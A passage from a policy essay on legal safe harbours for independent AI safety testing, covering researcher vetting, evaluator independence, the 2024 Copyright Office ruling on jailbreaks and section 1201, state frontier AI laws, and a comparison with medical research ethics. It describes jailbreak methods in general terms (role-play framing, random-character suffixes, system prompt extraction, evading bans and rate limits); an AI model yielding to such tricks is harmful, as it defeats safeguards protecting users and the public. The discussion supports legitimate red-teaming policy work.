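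The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers the FRONTIER Act's approach because private specialists bring expertise, greater capacity and competition. But if developers choose their own evaluators, those evaluators may compete by being accommodating as well as by being thorough.

Developers may settle some of this before Congress does. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump announced in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The relationships they form with these auditors now will probably shape any later licensing system.

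### Letting universities answer for their researchers

In their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues propose a less centralised approach, in which developers let trusted universities, government bodies and civil society organisations approve testers. Each institution would get its own API keys, approve its own network of researchers and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. The developer would keep ultimate control over access but would no longer review each researcher.

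The process might be quite simple for the university lab. The team gives its university a plan to ask ChatGPT several thousand questions about self-harm. A reviewer checks the plan's safeguards and issues a key. If OpenAI's systems flag the questions, staff can see which institution is behind them and call the reviewer before closing an account. If a student uses the key to get instructions for a weapon, staff can use the logs to trace the key to the university, which knows who had it.

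The researchers suggest starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US public programme that gives researchers computing power and other tools. AI developers already donate credits through it. NAIRR would help choose the partner institutions, including foreign universities and nonprofits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons. The scheme would achieve little if developers could pick a few friendly partners and leave out their critics.

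The University of Michigan set a precedent in social media research by acting as the trusted intermediary for access to Meta's user data. The precedent is useful partly because it shows that an intermediary can select researchers fairly and still have no control over what the company lets them study. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of a large collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election, called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta's staff did much of the data work, and the academics could study only what the company had agreed to share.

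It is also unclear what "responsible for any misuse" would mean. If the only penalty for serious misuse is that a university loses its keys, many universities would probably join. If a university has to pay for all the damage, its lawyers will approve only the safest projects, and the most valuable research will be rejected first. A fairer rule would hold the university liable only if it was careless in approving or supervising the project. The researcher would remain responsible for deliberate misuse.

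### People whom vetting leaves out

Every system of advance approval excludes some people who do good work. The Gizmodo journalists who studied Facebook's friend suggestions and Reid Southen, the artist who tested Midjourney, all worked without the backing of a research organisation. Southen might also have failed a test of commercial independence, because an image generator that copies artists' work threatens an artist's income. But that interest also gave him a reason to test the system and the knowledge to recognise what it was copying.

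Only dangerous access should require vetting, and anyone who follows published rules should be allowed to test a public product. Widening the definition of a vetted researcher to include everybody would be a mistake, because somebody still has to keep weapons instructions and model weights away from people who would misuse them.

The DSA already does something like this for data that is public on a platform. Researchers don't need to belong to a research organisation or promise to publish, but they must still be commercially independent, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. Nonprofit groups can therefore qualify, but a reporter at a commercial newspaper may not, because the newspaper sells its stories. For AI testing, a narrower condition than commercial independence would work better, like HackerOne's on building competing products.

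Delegated authorisation could help some outsiders do riskier work. A university could sponsor a journalist or an artist for a single project, check their precautions and issue a temporary key. But institutions would need a reason to sponsor people they don't know, especially if they were held responsible for them. A public body such as NAIRR could accept applications directly from people no university will sponsor.

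### Evaluators who depend on the companies they judge

Vetting can keep attackers out and still admit people who are too friendly to the developer. Khari Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One obvious pitfall is letting developers pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

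Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* paraphrases this as a rule that payment may not affect evaluators' independence, but the quoted condition is narrower. A developer could meet it by paying the full fee for a damning report, then hire a different evaluator the next year. Evaluators would still understand that harsh findings could lose them future work.

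The FRONTIER Act's July text has better defences. It requires a separate yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. A verification organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. This gives evaluators a financial reason to report problems. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would also report each year on whether the evaluators were still independent. *Congress moves at tech pace* links this provision to the lessons of finance.

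But the developer would still choose and hire the organisation, and there is good experimental evidence that this matters. A 2013 study by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan examined pollution audits of 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

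AI models are harder to measure than chimney emissions, and random assignment only works if there are enough qualified evaluators. Still, the Commerce Department could collect a fee from every large developer, assign the evaluators itself and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. Developers then couldn't reward a lenient evaluator with another contract.

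## Narrowing the prohibition instead of exempting researchers

Published rules, company permission and vetting all excuse testers for what would otherwise break a law or contract. Lawmakers and courts could instead narrow the prohibition so that it never covers legitimate testing. The lab that asks ChatGPT about overdoses would then need no excuse, and neither would an artist or a bored teenager who typed the same question. American hacking law has already moved this way. *Van Buren* made liability depend on whether a person was allowed to access part of a system, whatever their motive.

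The best argument for narrowing the prohibition is that the company or prosecutor must then show that the tester did the forbidden thing, such as breaking a digital lock. If there was no lock, a judge can dismiss the case early without asking whether the tester meant well. By contrast, people who rely on an exemption generally have to show that they meet its conditions, and a court may need a long trial to examine their purpose and precautions.

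A narrower prohibition also avoids the need to decide who counts as a researcher, so it would protect the Gizmodo journalists as much as a professor. An exemption can harm the people it leaves out. If Congress exempted university labs from a ban on jailbreaking, a court might infer that jailbreaking was illegal for everyone else. The US Copyright Office relied partly on this argument in 2024, when it refused an exemption for AI research that probably didn't violate section 1201 anyway.

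### The petition for AI research

Jonathan Weiss started the proceeding in 2023 by asking for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He proposed no wording for the exemption and did not take part in the hearings. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights' advice to the Librarian of Congress, describes the dispute in full.

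Three other supporters, HackerOne, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, wanted a much broader request that also covered sexual imagery, copyright infringement, other harmful outputs and non-generative AI systems. The Council first called this "alignment" research. Klyman and other academics, several of whom had written the 2024 safe harbour paper, preferred "trustworthiness" because it was more common and more broadly defined. The Council adopted that term, and Weiss endorsed the broader request.

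The supporters argued that the existing security exemption might not protect someone who gets a model to discriminate by race. They said researchers had to get past account requirements, rate limits and safeguards against harmful answers. In a joint letter that August, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) added limits on access to a model's outputs to this list and said such barriers were "not theoretical". They also argued that the research copied little or nothing, and that fear of section 1201 added to researchers' fear of losing their accounts.

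No AI developer opposed the petition under its own name. The opponents were ACT (an association of app makers), two bodies concerned with copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition called Joint Creators II. The disc bodies pointed out that manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, so an exemption for AI systems might let people break the protection on films. Joint Creators II's representative said the exemption could reach "any computer under the sun".

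The opponents' better argument was that nobody had identified a digital lock that researchers needed to break. The developers' terms of service stopped the research, and the Copyright Office has no power to waive those. The opponents added that Congress should settle AI policy, and that a copyright proceeding was the wrong place to make new law.

The supporters also made a mistake in their draft by copying the security exemption's condition about lawful acquisition or the operator's authorisation. The Register observed that researchers who had the operator's authorisation would not need an exemption.

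### The advice from government and the refusal

The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. Senator Mark Warner made the same point in May. The Register agreed that the research was valuable but refused the exemption on other grounds.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Register must consult, went further in its advice, a letter of 24 September headed *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024). According to the Register's summary, NTIA supported an exemption without the condition about authorisation. It believed the academics who said section 1201 deterred them separately from the risk of a ban. It also reasoned that breaking a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than breaking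 section 1201, so the agreement could not explain all the deterrence.

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, recommended refusal on 18 October 2024, and the Librarian agreed later that month. Perlmutter accepted that the research probably infringed no copyright. But the supporters had to show that section 1201 itself was blocking the research. She thought the obstacle was the developers' control over their own services, which lets them close a tester's account whether or not section 1201 exists.

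Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the decision was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes her as saying that an exemption would not "resolve or ameliorate" the problems the petitioners had described.

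### Why a jailbreak is not circumvention

Section 1201 applies only if a technical measure "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work and someone decrypts, bypasses, disables or otherwise defeats that measure. A measure effectively controls access if, in normal use, a person must supply information or apply a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. The Register applied these requirements to each barrier the supporters had described.

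A login is clearly an access control, because the user must supply a password or key. Someone who broke in through a back door could therefore violate section 1201. But a banned researcher who registers again with a different credit card and phone number has a valid login, and the system admits them as designed. Most federal trial courts that have considered the point have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. The Register added that this was "not an approval" of the practice.

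A rate limit requires a user to wait, not to supply anything, so the Register did not think it controlled access in the statutory sense. Some researchers write scripts that pause for longer after each error message. This is closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it. Others switch between internet addresses. For this practice, the Register relied on a 2016 case about a website that blocked traffic from certain cloud and internet providers. The court rejected the claim because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

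To prevent harmful answers, some developers run separate filters on questions and answers, some add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, and most train the model to refuse. The Register found that none of these safeguards requires a key or process before a person can use the system, and that an almost infinite variety of prompts gets past them. One study in the record found that OpenAI's filters missed phishing content 60% of the time even without an attack.

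A jailbreak prompt also goes through the same processing as any other prompt. In one study the supporters cited, a chatbot refused a question about malware, then answered when the question was part of a role-play. The researcher had defeated the purpose of the safeguard without disabling anything. The Register thought that adding a string of seemingly random characters to a prompt to get past the model's training came closest to traditional circumvention, but she doubted that even this would qualify. She had similar doubts about fine-tuning, partly because customers who fine-tune a model for harmless reasons can weaken its safeguards by accident.

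This reasoning is convincing for the lab that gets overdose advice by telling the model that its question is for homework, but less convincing when a tester extracts something that already exists. NTIA agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits but thought that a jailbreak could be circumvention if it made a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. NTIA has a point, because a system prompt is written text that may be copyrighted, and the developer has tried to keep it from users. The Register replied only that jailbreaking, as the record described it, was unlikely to count as circumvention.

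### What the refusal gave researchers

The supporters had trouble finding research that section 1201 had stopped. One team had limited its tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because of account suspensions and rate limits, but did not mention legal risk. Southen opened two more accounts after Midjourney banned him and finished the project. The Register also found many published studies of commercial chatbots whose authors reported no interference. This standard of proof is hard to meet because people who abandon a project rarely publish the fact. The Register said that supporters could prove deterrence without a lawsuit or threatening letter, but wanted evidence more specific than general statements of fear.

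Several supporters were fairly pleased with the result. HackerOne titled its response *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the reasons for the refusal "actually good news", because the Office had said that common techniques such as jailbreak prompts do not violate section 1201 on their own.

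The Office's reading is in some ways better for researchers than an exemption, because it applies to everyone and does not expire after three years. It should also help people who publish their methods. A temporary exemption leaves in place the separate ban on distributing circumvention tools, but the Office's reading should narrow that ban too, because it depends on the same definition of circumvention. If a jailbreak prompt circumvents nothing, a paper that prints the prompt should not count as distributing a circumvention tool.

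But an exemption is a regulation that a defendant can rely on in court, whereas the Register's 2024 reading is an agency's opinion, and the Register repeatedly tied it to a limited record. A judge could disagree with it, especially about system prompts. The Register also considered only online services. A researcher might have to break the encryption on a talking toy to find out whether the AI model inside treats children differently depending on their accent. The security exemption may not help, because the bias is not a security flaw, and the 2024 reading does not help, because breaking encryption is plainly circumvention.

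As a partial solution, NTIA had suggested reading "security flaw or vulnerability" in the existing exemption to include some biased or discriminatory outputs. The Register declined. Nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption, and its conditions on lawful acquisition or authorisation would still have excluded most of the research in the record. The Register also had "significant reservations" about ever exempting work on servers that researchers have no legal right to use. Besides the risk of abuse, each answer uses the developer's computing power, and heavy unauthorised use might make free services harder to offer.

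In practice, the remaining risk looks small for someone who only sends prompts. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Unbalanced Interests* reports that rights holders rarely use the ban on circumvention, and the 2024 record contained no sign that a developer had used it to deter this kind of testing.

### The proceeding now under way

The next round of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office issued its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October 2026 and sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Evidence from supporters is due by 7 December 2026, evidence from opponents by 22 February 2027, and replies by 22 March 2027.

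It is not yet clear whether any of the ten classes covers AI research. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, lists six of them: captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, repair and two for video games. None of these concerns AI testing, but it does not name the other four. If AI testing is not among those four, its supporters will probably have to wait for an exemption that starts in October 2030, because petitions were due on 24 August.

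The Office does plan to renew the security-research exemption in its current form, along with the exemptions that let academics at nonprofit institutions analyse large collections of texts and films. According to Gayed, the notice confirms that these academics may break digital locks to compile training data for AI models. This helps people who build models but not those who test models built by others.

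The exemption for repairing medical devices is the only one that the Office will not renew automatically. On 1 September a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of device makers' challenge to the exemption. Eight weeks later the Office reopened the question of renewal because manufacturers and entertainment companies had submitted new objections. Hospital technicians therefore have to argue their case again, and researchers might prefer a law that never prohibited their work so that they can avoid the same problem.

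### State laws and the meaning of "cyberattack"

Definitions also matter in the new state laws on frontier AI, the most capable models. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for people who report security flaws, reviewed ten measures from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four are now law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. These laws generally require large developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents.

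The ten create no offence or liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbour for authorised, good-faith security research that uses a frontier model. The review is mainly about people who use AI as a tool to test other systems, such as a consultant hired by a hospital to look for weaknesses in its network. These people depend on the model complying with their requests.

Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has not become law, would require developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". The bill does not distinguish an attacker from a consultant with a signed contract. Its definition of "deploy" excludes a developer's evaluation of its own model, but this doesn't help a researcher who uses that model to test another system. An Illinois bill with the same wording has been in committee since April 2025.

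California's law instead refers to a model that carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Illinois, New York and Connecticut use the same formula. Connecticut also limits its definition of a cyberattack to access that is "without authorization" or goes beyond the permission given, so an authorised test cannot be one. The access must also damage data or a system or make it harder to use.

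The table applies these wordings to the hospital. It leaves out the minimum amount of harm each measure requires.

| Situation | Michigan's bill | California's law | Connecticut's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consultant tests the network with permission and asks a model for help | Nothing clearly excludes it | Excluded, because a person directs the work | Excluded, because the hospital authorised it and a person directs it |
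| The consultant leaves an AI agent testing overnight, with permission | Nothing clearly excludes it | Possibly included, because nobody is supervising | Excluded, because the hospital authorised it |
| A criminal directs a model to attack the network | Included | Excluded, because a person directs the attack | Excluded, because a person directs the attack |

The last row shows the problem with drafting a law around autonomy. The California formula leaves both the consultant and the criminal outside the prohibition if they stay at the keyboard. Whether the person had authorisation distinguishes the two much better.

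Narrowing the prohibition works less neatly when the system being tested is the AI model itself. OpenAI forbids unsolicited safety testing, so it could argue that the university lab exceeds its authorisation. The lab would still fall outside Connecticut's definition, which also requires impairment of data or a system, because reading a chatbot's answers impairs neither. The impairment requirement matters most for independent testers, who usually lack the company's permission.

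### From a duty on developers to a refusal

These definitions apply only to enormous harms. Michigan's bill requires more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and the California group sets the human toll at more than 50. New Jersey's bill sets it at 25 deaths and does not mention cyberattacks. No authorised test causes harm close to these thresholds, so read literally, the measures do not apply to ordinary security research.

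Disclose.io argues that the measures could still affect authorised security testing, though it labels this an inference. A developer cannot wait for a catastrophe before acting on its safety framework, so it has to restrict the abilities that might cause one. An ability that helps a consultant find a weakness in a hospital's network can also help an attacker find it. When a request looks like hacking and the developer cannot tell who authorised it, a legal duty to reduce cyberattack risk gives the developer one more reason to refuse, and most of the measures give it no reason to check for authorisation first.

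The inference is plausible but hard to test. Developers refused hacking requests before any state drafted these rules, as the review acknowledges, so the law may not be the cause of a refusal today. Commercial pressure can also lead developers to loosen safeguards, as Anthropic did with its biology safeguards after California had passed its law. Better evidence would come from a developer's internal records, or from comparing refusals before and after a law took effect.

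If the inference is right, its effect will depend on a few companies. New York's law and a Massachusetts bill apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and most researchers who want a leading model have to use one made by those developers.

Connecticut's definition would help only a little. It excludes authorised tests from the disasters a developer must plan for, but the developer may still refuse to help with such a test. A safe harbour could also forbid the developer to treat an authorised test as misuse. The developer would then need some way to check the authorisation, such as a copy of the hospital's letter, which would bring back part of the vetting that a narrow definition was supposed to avoid.

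### What a narrower offence cannot reach

The 2024 refusal also shows that clarifying a definition in one statute can leave researchers exposed under other laws. The university lab can now be fairly confident that its jailbreaks do not violate section 1201, but OpenAI can still close its accounts and sue for breach of contract. If OpenAI has told the team in writing to stay away, registering again is probably not circumvention, but it could still be unauthorised access under the CFAA. State computer crime laws add their own definitions.

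Legislators could narrow these other laws one at a time. They could also make contract terms that forbid safety testing unenforceable, so that a company could not sue over the test itself. The EU has a similar rule for social media, and X broke it by banning eligible researchers from collecting public data. But that rule protects only researchers who meet the EU's conditions. A legislature that voided such terms for everyone would have to define safety testing so that a rival could not pass off copying as a test, and that definition would raise the question of good faith again.

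Account bans are harder still to address, because a developer can stop serving customers without accusing them of any wrong. Changing the definition of an offence cannot keep an account open, so the developer must be under a duty to do so, like the promises to reinstate researchers that Longpre and colleagues proposed. The developer then needs to know which customers the duty covers. A narrow offence works best for conduct that should be lawful for everybody, such as asking a public chatbot an awkward question, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to keep serving someone who has asked 200 questions about overdoses.

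## Whether purpose can mark the boundary: research and quality improvement in medicine

A developer that sees one account ask 200 questions about overdoses will want to know why. Most definitions of good-faith research also depend on the tester's purpose. American medicine has used purpose since the 1970s to decide which projects need ethics review, and the results are discouraging. The hardest cases involve quality improvement, systematic work to improve an organisation's own service, which often looks just like research.

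### How US law defines research

The distinction goes back to *The Belmont Report*, a 1979 statement of research ethics by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. Congress created the commission in 1974, after the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from Black men with syphilis so they could keep observing the disease.

The commission separated research from practice by what each is designed to do. Practice aims solely to benefit a particular patient and has a reasonable chance of success. Research tests a hypothesis to draw conclusions and add to general knowledge. A surgeon who tries a new technique on one patient is not doing research merely because the technique is new. But if a project mixes the two, "any element of research" is enough to require review. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations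 of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a "segregation model".

The federal regulation that followed, known as the Common Rule, uses similar words. It now defines research as "a systematic investigation", which can include testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (45 CFR 46.102(l)). Federally funded research involving people normally needs approval from an institutional review board (an ethics committee) and consent from the participants. Many universities apply the same rules to research without federal money.

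The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) also lists four activities that do not count as research, even if they fit the definition:

- journalism, history and similar work about specific individuals
- public health surveillance
- the collection of evidence for criminal investigations
- authorised national security operations

Quality improvement is not on the list, although the government proposed in 2015 to exclude some of it. Officials seem not to have trusted the definition to exclude even journalism, since they put it on the list.

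### The Keystone project

Central venous catheters are tubes that doctors place in large veins near the heart, and they can let bacteria into the blood. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues estimated in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006) that these infections might kill up to 28,000 people a year in American intensive-care units. In October 2003 Johns Hopkins University and the Michigan Health and Hospital Association began Keystone ICU, a statewide project to prevent the infections.

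The project promoted five practices that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended. Staff had to wash their hands, use full protective coverings, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the catheter at the groin if possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. They worked from a checklist, and a colleague stopped anyone who skipped a step unless it was an emergency.

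Of the 108 units that agreed to take part, 103 supplied data. The researchers measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days. A catheter-day is one patient having a catheter for one day. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate an overall reduction of up to 66%. They had not assigned units at random, because every team wanted the programme and wanted to choose when to start. They acknowledged that this made it harder to prove that the programme had caused the fall.

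The Johns Hopkins review board had classified the project as exempt from full review, so nobody asked the patients for consent. After the results appeared, someone complained in writing to the Office for Human Research Protections, the federal agency that enforces the Common Rule. Johns Hopkins replied that the Michigan hospitals had been doing quality improvement.

In July the Office for Human Research Protections (2007) rejected that defence. The board had used an exemption for studies of existing records, but the infection data did not exist when the researchers applied. The agency also found that the project was research, mostly because of how the team had described it. The team had stated hypotheses in its application, ticked the box for human subjects research on the grant form, and referred throughout the published article to the "study intervention". The agency added that quality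 improvement "can also be research", and that both patients and staff had been research subjects.

By November, Johns Hopkins had told the lead researcher, Peter Pronovost, to suspend the project and was auditing its other improvement work, according to a second letter from the Office for Human Research Protections (2007). The university was responding to the agency's finding, but O'Reilly (2008) reported that the agency itself had ordered the hospitals to stop collecting data, and that each hospital now needed approval from a review board. Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan* described a "storm of protest" from people in quality improvement who feared that their own projects might be next.

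### A reversal that left the finding in place

The agency closed the case in February 2008 and let the work continue, but it did not withdraw its finding about the original project (Office for Human Research Protections, 2008). It said the work had since "evolved". The federal grant had ended, hospitals were using the checklist purely for patient care, and they were sending Johns Hopkins only data that did not identify anyone.

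The agency, the Office for Human Research Protections, added that the original research would probably have qualified for an expedited review, which one board member can carry out, and for a waiver of consent. Its acting director, Ivor Pritchard, said in the press statement *OHRP Concludes Case Regarding Johns Hopkins University Research on Hospital Infections* (2008) that the rules "should not have inhibited this activity". This is not very reassuring, because a large university with its own review boards had misunderstood the rules.

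Pronovost then asked about taking the same five-part programme to other states. In July the Office for Human Research Protections (2008) replied that this would not be research, because the hospitals believed the programme worked and wanted only to improve care. Johns Hopkins's study of the results would be research, but it would need no review because the infection figures identified nobody and the staff surveys were anonymous.

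The agency suggested asking, for future projects, whether anyone introduced the programme for research or "altered or controlled" it to answer a research question. If not, the programme is separate from the study of its results, and the rules can apply to the study alone.

Asking about purpose is helpful, but the answer can be a poor guide to which patients need protection. A patient in Michigan in 2004 and a patient in another state in 2008 could have had the same nurse's checks and the same antiseptic, but only the first was a research subject. The evidence for the programme was stronger by 2008, but its five practices were already standard recommendations in 2004.

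### Why the usual markers fail

The word "systematic" excludes almost no quality improvement work from the definition of research. *The Ethics of Using Quality Improvement Methods in Health Care* (Lynn, Baily and colleagues, 2007) defines quality improvement as "systematic, data-guided activities" meant to improve care immediately in a particular place. A hospital could avoid the research label by measuring less carefully, but that would be worse for patients. Lynn and colleagues warn that costly review gives managers a reason to change care without monitoring the effects, or to leave a bad system alone.

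"Generalizable" can be read in two ways, and neither separates research from quality improvement well. If generalizable knowledge must apply to most similar situations, now and in the future, very few improvement projects produce it. If it only has to apply to some other people or places, almost all of them do. For example, a hospital that learns to keep its catheter supplies on one cart has learned something other hospitals can use, whether or not it meant to produce knowledge for them.

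A draft of the federal privacy rule for medical records, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), defined generalizable knowledge as health knowledge that can apply to populations beyond the one an organisation serves. The final rule dropped this explanation and kept the general term, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*.

Intent to publish seems more promising because it leaves evidence, such as a draft or a conference booking. But HHS, the federal health department, says in its quality improvement guidance that a plan to publish does not settle whether a project is research. People publish ordinary improvement work because others may find it useful, and a project can be research even if nobody publishes it. Guidance from NIH (2026), the government's main medical research agency, also allows people to publish improvement work without ethics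 review, provided they make clear what kind of work it was.

Projects with mixed purposes are harder to classify. The HIPAA privacy rule treats a study as quality improvement if generalizable knowledge is not its "primary purpose". Under the Common Rule, a secondary research purpose is enough to make a project research. The same project can therefore count as ordinary hospital business under HIPAA and as research under the Common Rule. The words "solely" and "primarily" create a similar problem in security law.

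### How consistently officials classify projects

Two federal agencies have openly disagreed about whether the same project needed ethics review. *The Ethics of Using QI Methods to Improve Health Care Quality* (Baily, Bottrell and colleagues, 2006) describes a kidney specialist who co-wrote an article in 2000 about improving dialysis for Medicare patients. Some time later, his university audited its staff's publications and told him that the project was human subjects research and should have had ethics review. The Medicare agency, which had commissioned the work, said the project did not need review. The Office for Human Research Protections sided with the university, and the two agencies still disagreed when the report was published.

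Review boards also differ in how they treat the same study. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues reported that they had submitted one observational study, designed to qualify for expedited review, to the boards of 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Ten boards gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, one exempted it and one rejected it as too risky. The researchers estimated that the approval process took about 4,680 hours of staff time.

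That study measured how strictly boards review projects everyone calls research, so it is only indirect evidence about the line between research and quality improvement. Peter Lindenauer and colleagues examined that line more directly in a 2002 survey. They gave hospital quality directors, review board chairs and medical journal editors the same hypothetical projects, and the groups often disagreed about which ones needed review. Both studies are old, and clearer guidance may have helped since. But people drawing a similar line for AI testing would start with less experience and fewer precedents than these boards had.

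### Keeping the line but looking for visible signs

The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, brought together ethicists, doctors, managers and regulators to work on the problem, and they published their conclusions in 2006 and 2007. They wanted to keep the distinction but stop relying only on what the person in charge intended. Lynn and colleagues list five characteristics that suggest an improvement project is also research:

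- It tests something beyond current knowledge, such as a new treatment.
- It assigns patients to groups at random to make comparisons more reliable.
- It deliberately delays feedback from the data, especially to avoid bias.
- Its key members include researchers with no lasting commitment to improving care at that site.
- Outsiders fund, sponsor or take a substantial part in it.

A project intended as both research and quality improvement would need research review, perhaps by a board that specialises in quality improvement. Hospitals would supervise other improvement projects as part of normal care. Patients would agree to low-risk improvement work when they agreed to treatment. They would have a duty to take part because everyone benefits from a hospital that learns from its mistakes, but that duty would not extend to research.

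The group also proposed a narrow reading of the Common Rule to keep most improvement work out of the research category. Research would mean work designed to increase "enduring knowledge about the nature and function of human beings and their environment". This reasonably describes a drug trial, but not an effort to get doctors to wash their hands.

The visible signs are better evidence than a statement of purpose because a reviewer can find them in the project's design, but they can still mislead. A clinic that randomly sends patients one of two reminder letters imposes almost no risk, while a hospital that reorganises its emergency department without randomising anything might do real harm. Most of the authors disclosed that they earned part of their income from improvement work, so they had some interest in keeping it free of research review.

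### Judging projects by risk and burden

Kass, Faden and colleagues took the criticism further in their 2013 paper *The Research-Treatment Distinction*. They argued that the distinction is a bad way to decide which activities need ethical oversight, and that the amount of oversight should depend on the risks and burdens a project imposes on patients. Pronovost, whose project the government had stopped, co-wrote the paper.

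They argue against the supposed differences one at a time. *Towards a national genomics medicine service* applies their argument to a British genetics project and summarises several of its points. Ordinary care continually produces general knowledge and often involves systematic data collection. It can expose patients to pointless tests and repeated hospital visits, burdens that people usually associate with research. It is not always tailored to the individual, because the treatment available depends partly on where a patient lives and which doctor they see.

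Kass and colleagues concluded that the system protects patients too little from risky treatment and too much from low-risk improvement research, according to Innovation Toronto's *Johns Hopkins bioethicists lead a call to reform the ethical foundation*. They said that more than half of medical treatments lack sufficient proof that they work. A doctor can prescribe one of two such treatments out of habit without ethics review, but usually needs approval to assign them at random to find out which is better.

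The main objection is that purpose can itself create a risk. A doctor who only wants a patient to recover will change a failing treatment, but a researcher may be tempted to continue it to complete the data, as happened in an extreme form at Tuskegee. Lynn and colleagues make this point when explaining why research should be voluntary and independently reviewed.

Kass and colleagues can reply that a reviewer should treat such a conflict of interest as one of the risks. That seems right, but then purpose still matters as a warning sign, and somebody has to measure the risk. *Learning health care systems* agrees that the old line is vague, but notes that with a new name for the grey area, a hospital would still not know how much oversight each project needs.

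Researchers have tried to supply the missing method. *A risk screening tool for ethical appraisal of evidence-generating initiatives* proposes screening projects by risk because attempts to separate research from practice have proved "unsatisfactory". *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research* would send improvement projects and research on improvement to the same specialised committees, on the grounds that the two are indistinguishable. *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles* summarises a companion framework by Faden and colleagues, which sets out seven obligations for a health system that learns as it treats patients. These include avoiding non-clinical burdens on patients and addressing health inequalities, and a reviewer could apply all seven without deciding whether the project was research.

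### What the official guidance asks now

American guidance keeps the distinction and explains it mainly through examples. HHS says a clinic is not doing research if it introduces a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then checks whether errors fall. If a hospital introduces an untested treatment partly to gather scientific evidence about how well it works, the project may be both research and quality improvement. HHS wrote this guidance before it revised the Common Rule, but says the guidance still reflects its general thinking. NIH also considers whether an organisation gives an intervention to some patients, staff or hospitals and withholds it from others.

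British hospitals use more categories. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research in the health service, publishes a table that distinguishes research, service evaluation, clinical audit and the usual work of public health. The first three matter most here.

| | Research | Service evaluation | Clinical audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it asks | A question whose answer should produce generalisable or transferable knowledge | What standard does this service achieve? | Does this service meet a set standard? |
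| What patients receive | Possibly a new treatment or service | Treatment or services already in use | Treatment or services already in use |
| Random assignment | Possible | No | No |
| Research ethics committee | Normally required | Not required | Not required |

The authority's online tool uses three questions: does the project assign people to groups at random, does it change care from accepted standards, and is it designed to produce generalisable findings? A yes to any of them makes the project research. The first two are easy to check from a plan, but the third raises the same problem as in the United States.

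### When the label becomes worth having

In medicine, calling a project research brings paperwork, delay and sometimes the duty to ask thousands of people for consent, so people have a reason to call their work quality improvement instead. An AI safe harbour would create the opposite incentive. It would protect researchers from lawsuits and perhaps stop the developer from closing their accounts, which would give people a reason to call their work research even when it was not.

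The dispute over the Common Rule is therefore only partial evidence about how a safe harbour would work. It shows that sincere people struggle to classify their own projects, but most of them were trying to avoid having their work classified as research. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a closer comparison because it rewards hospitals for using the improvement label.

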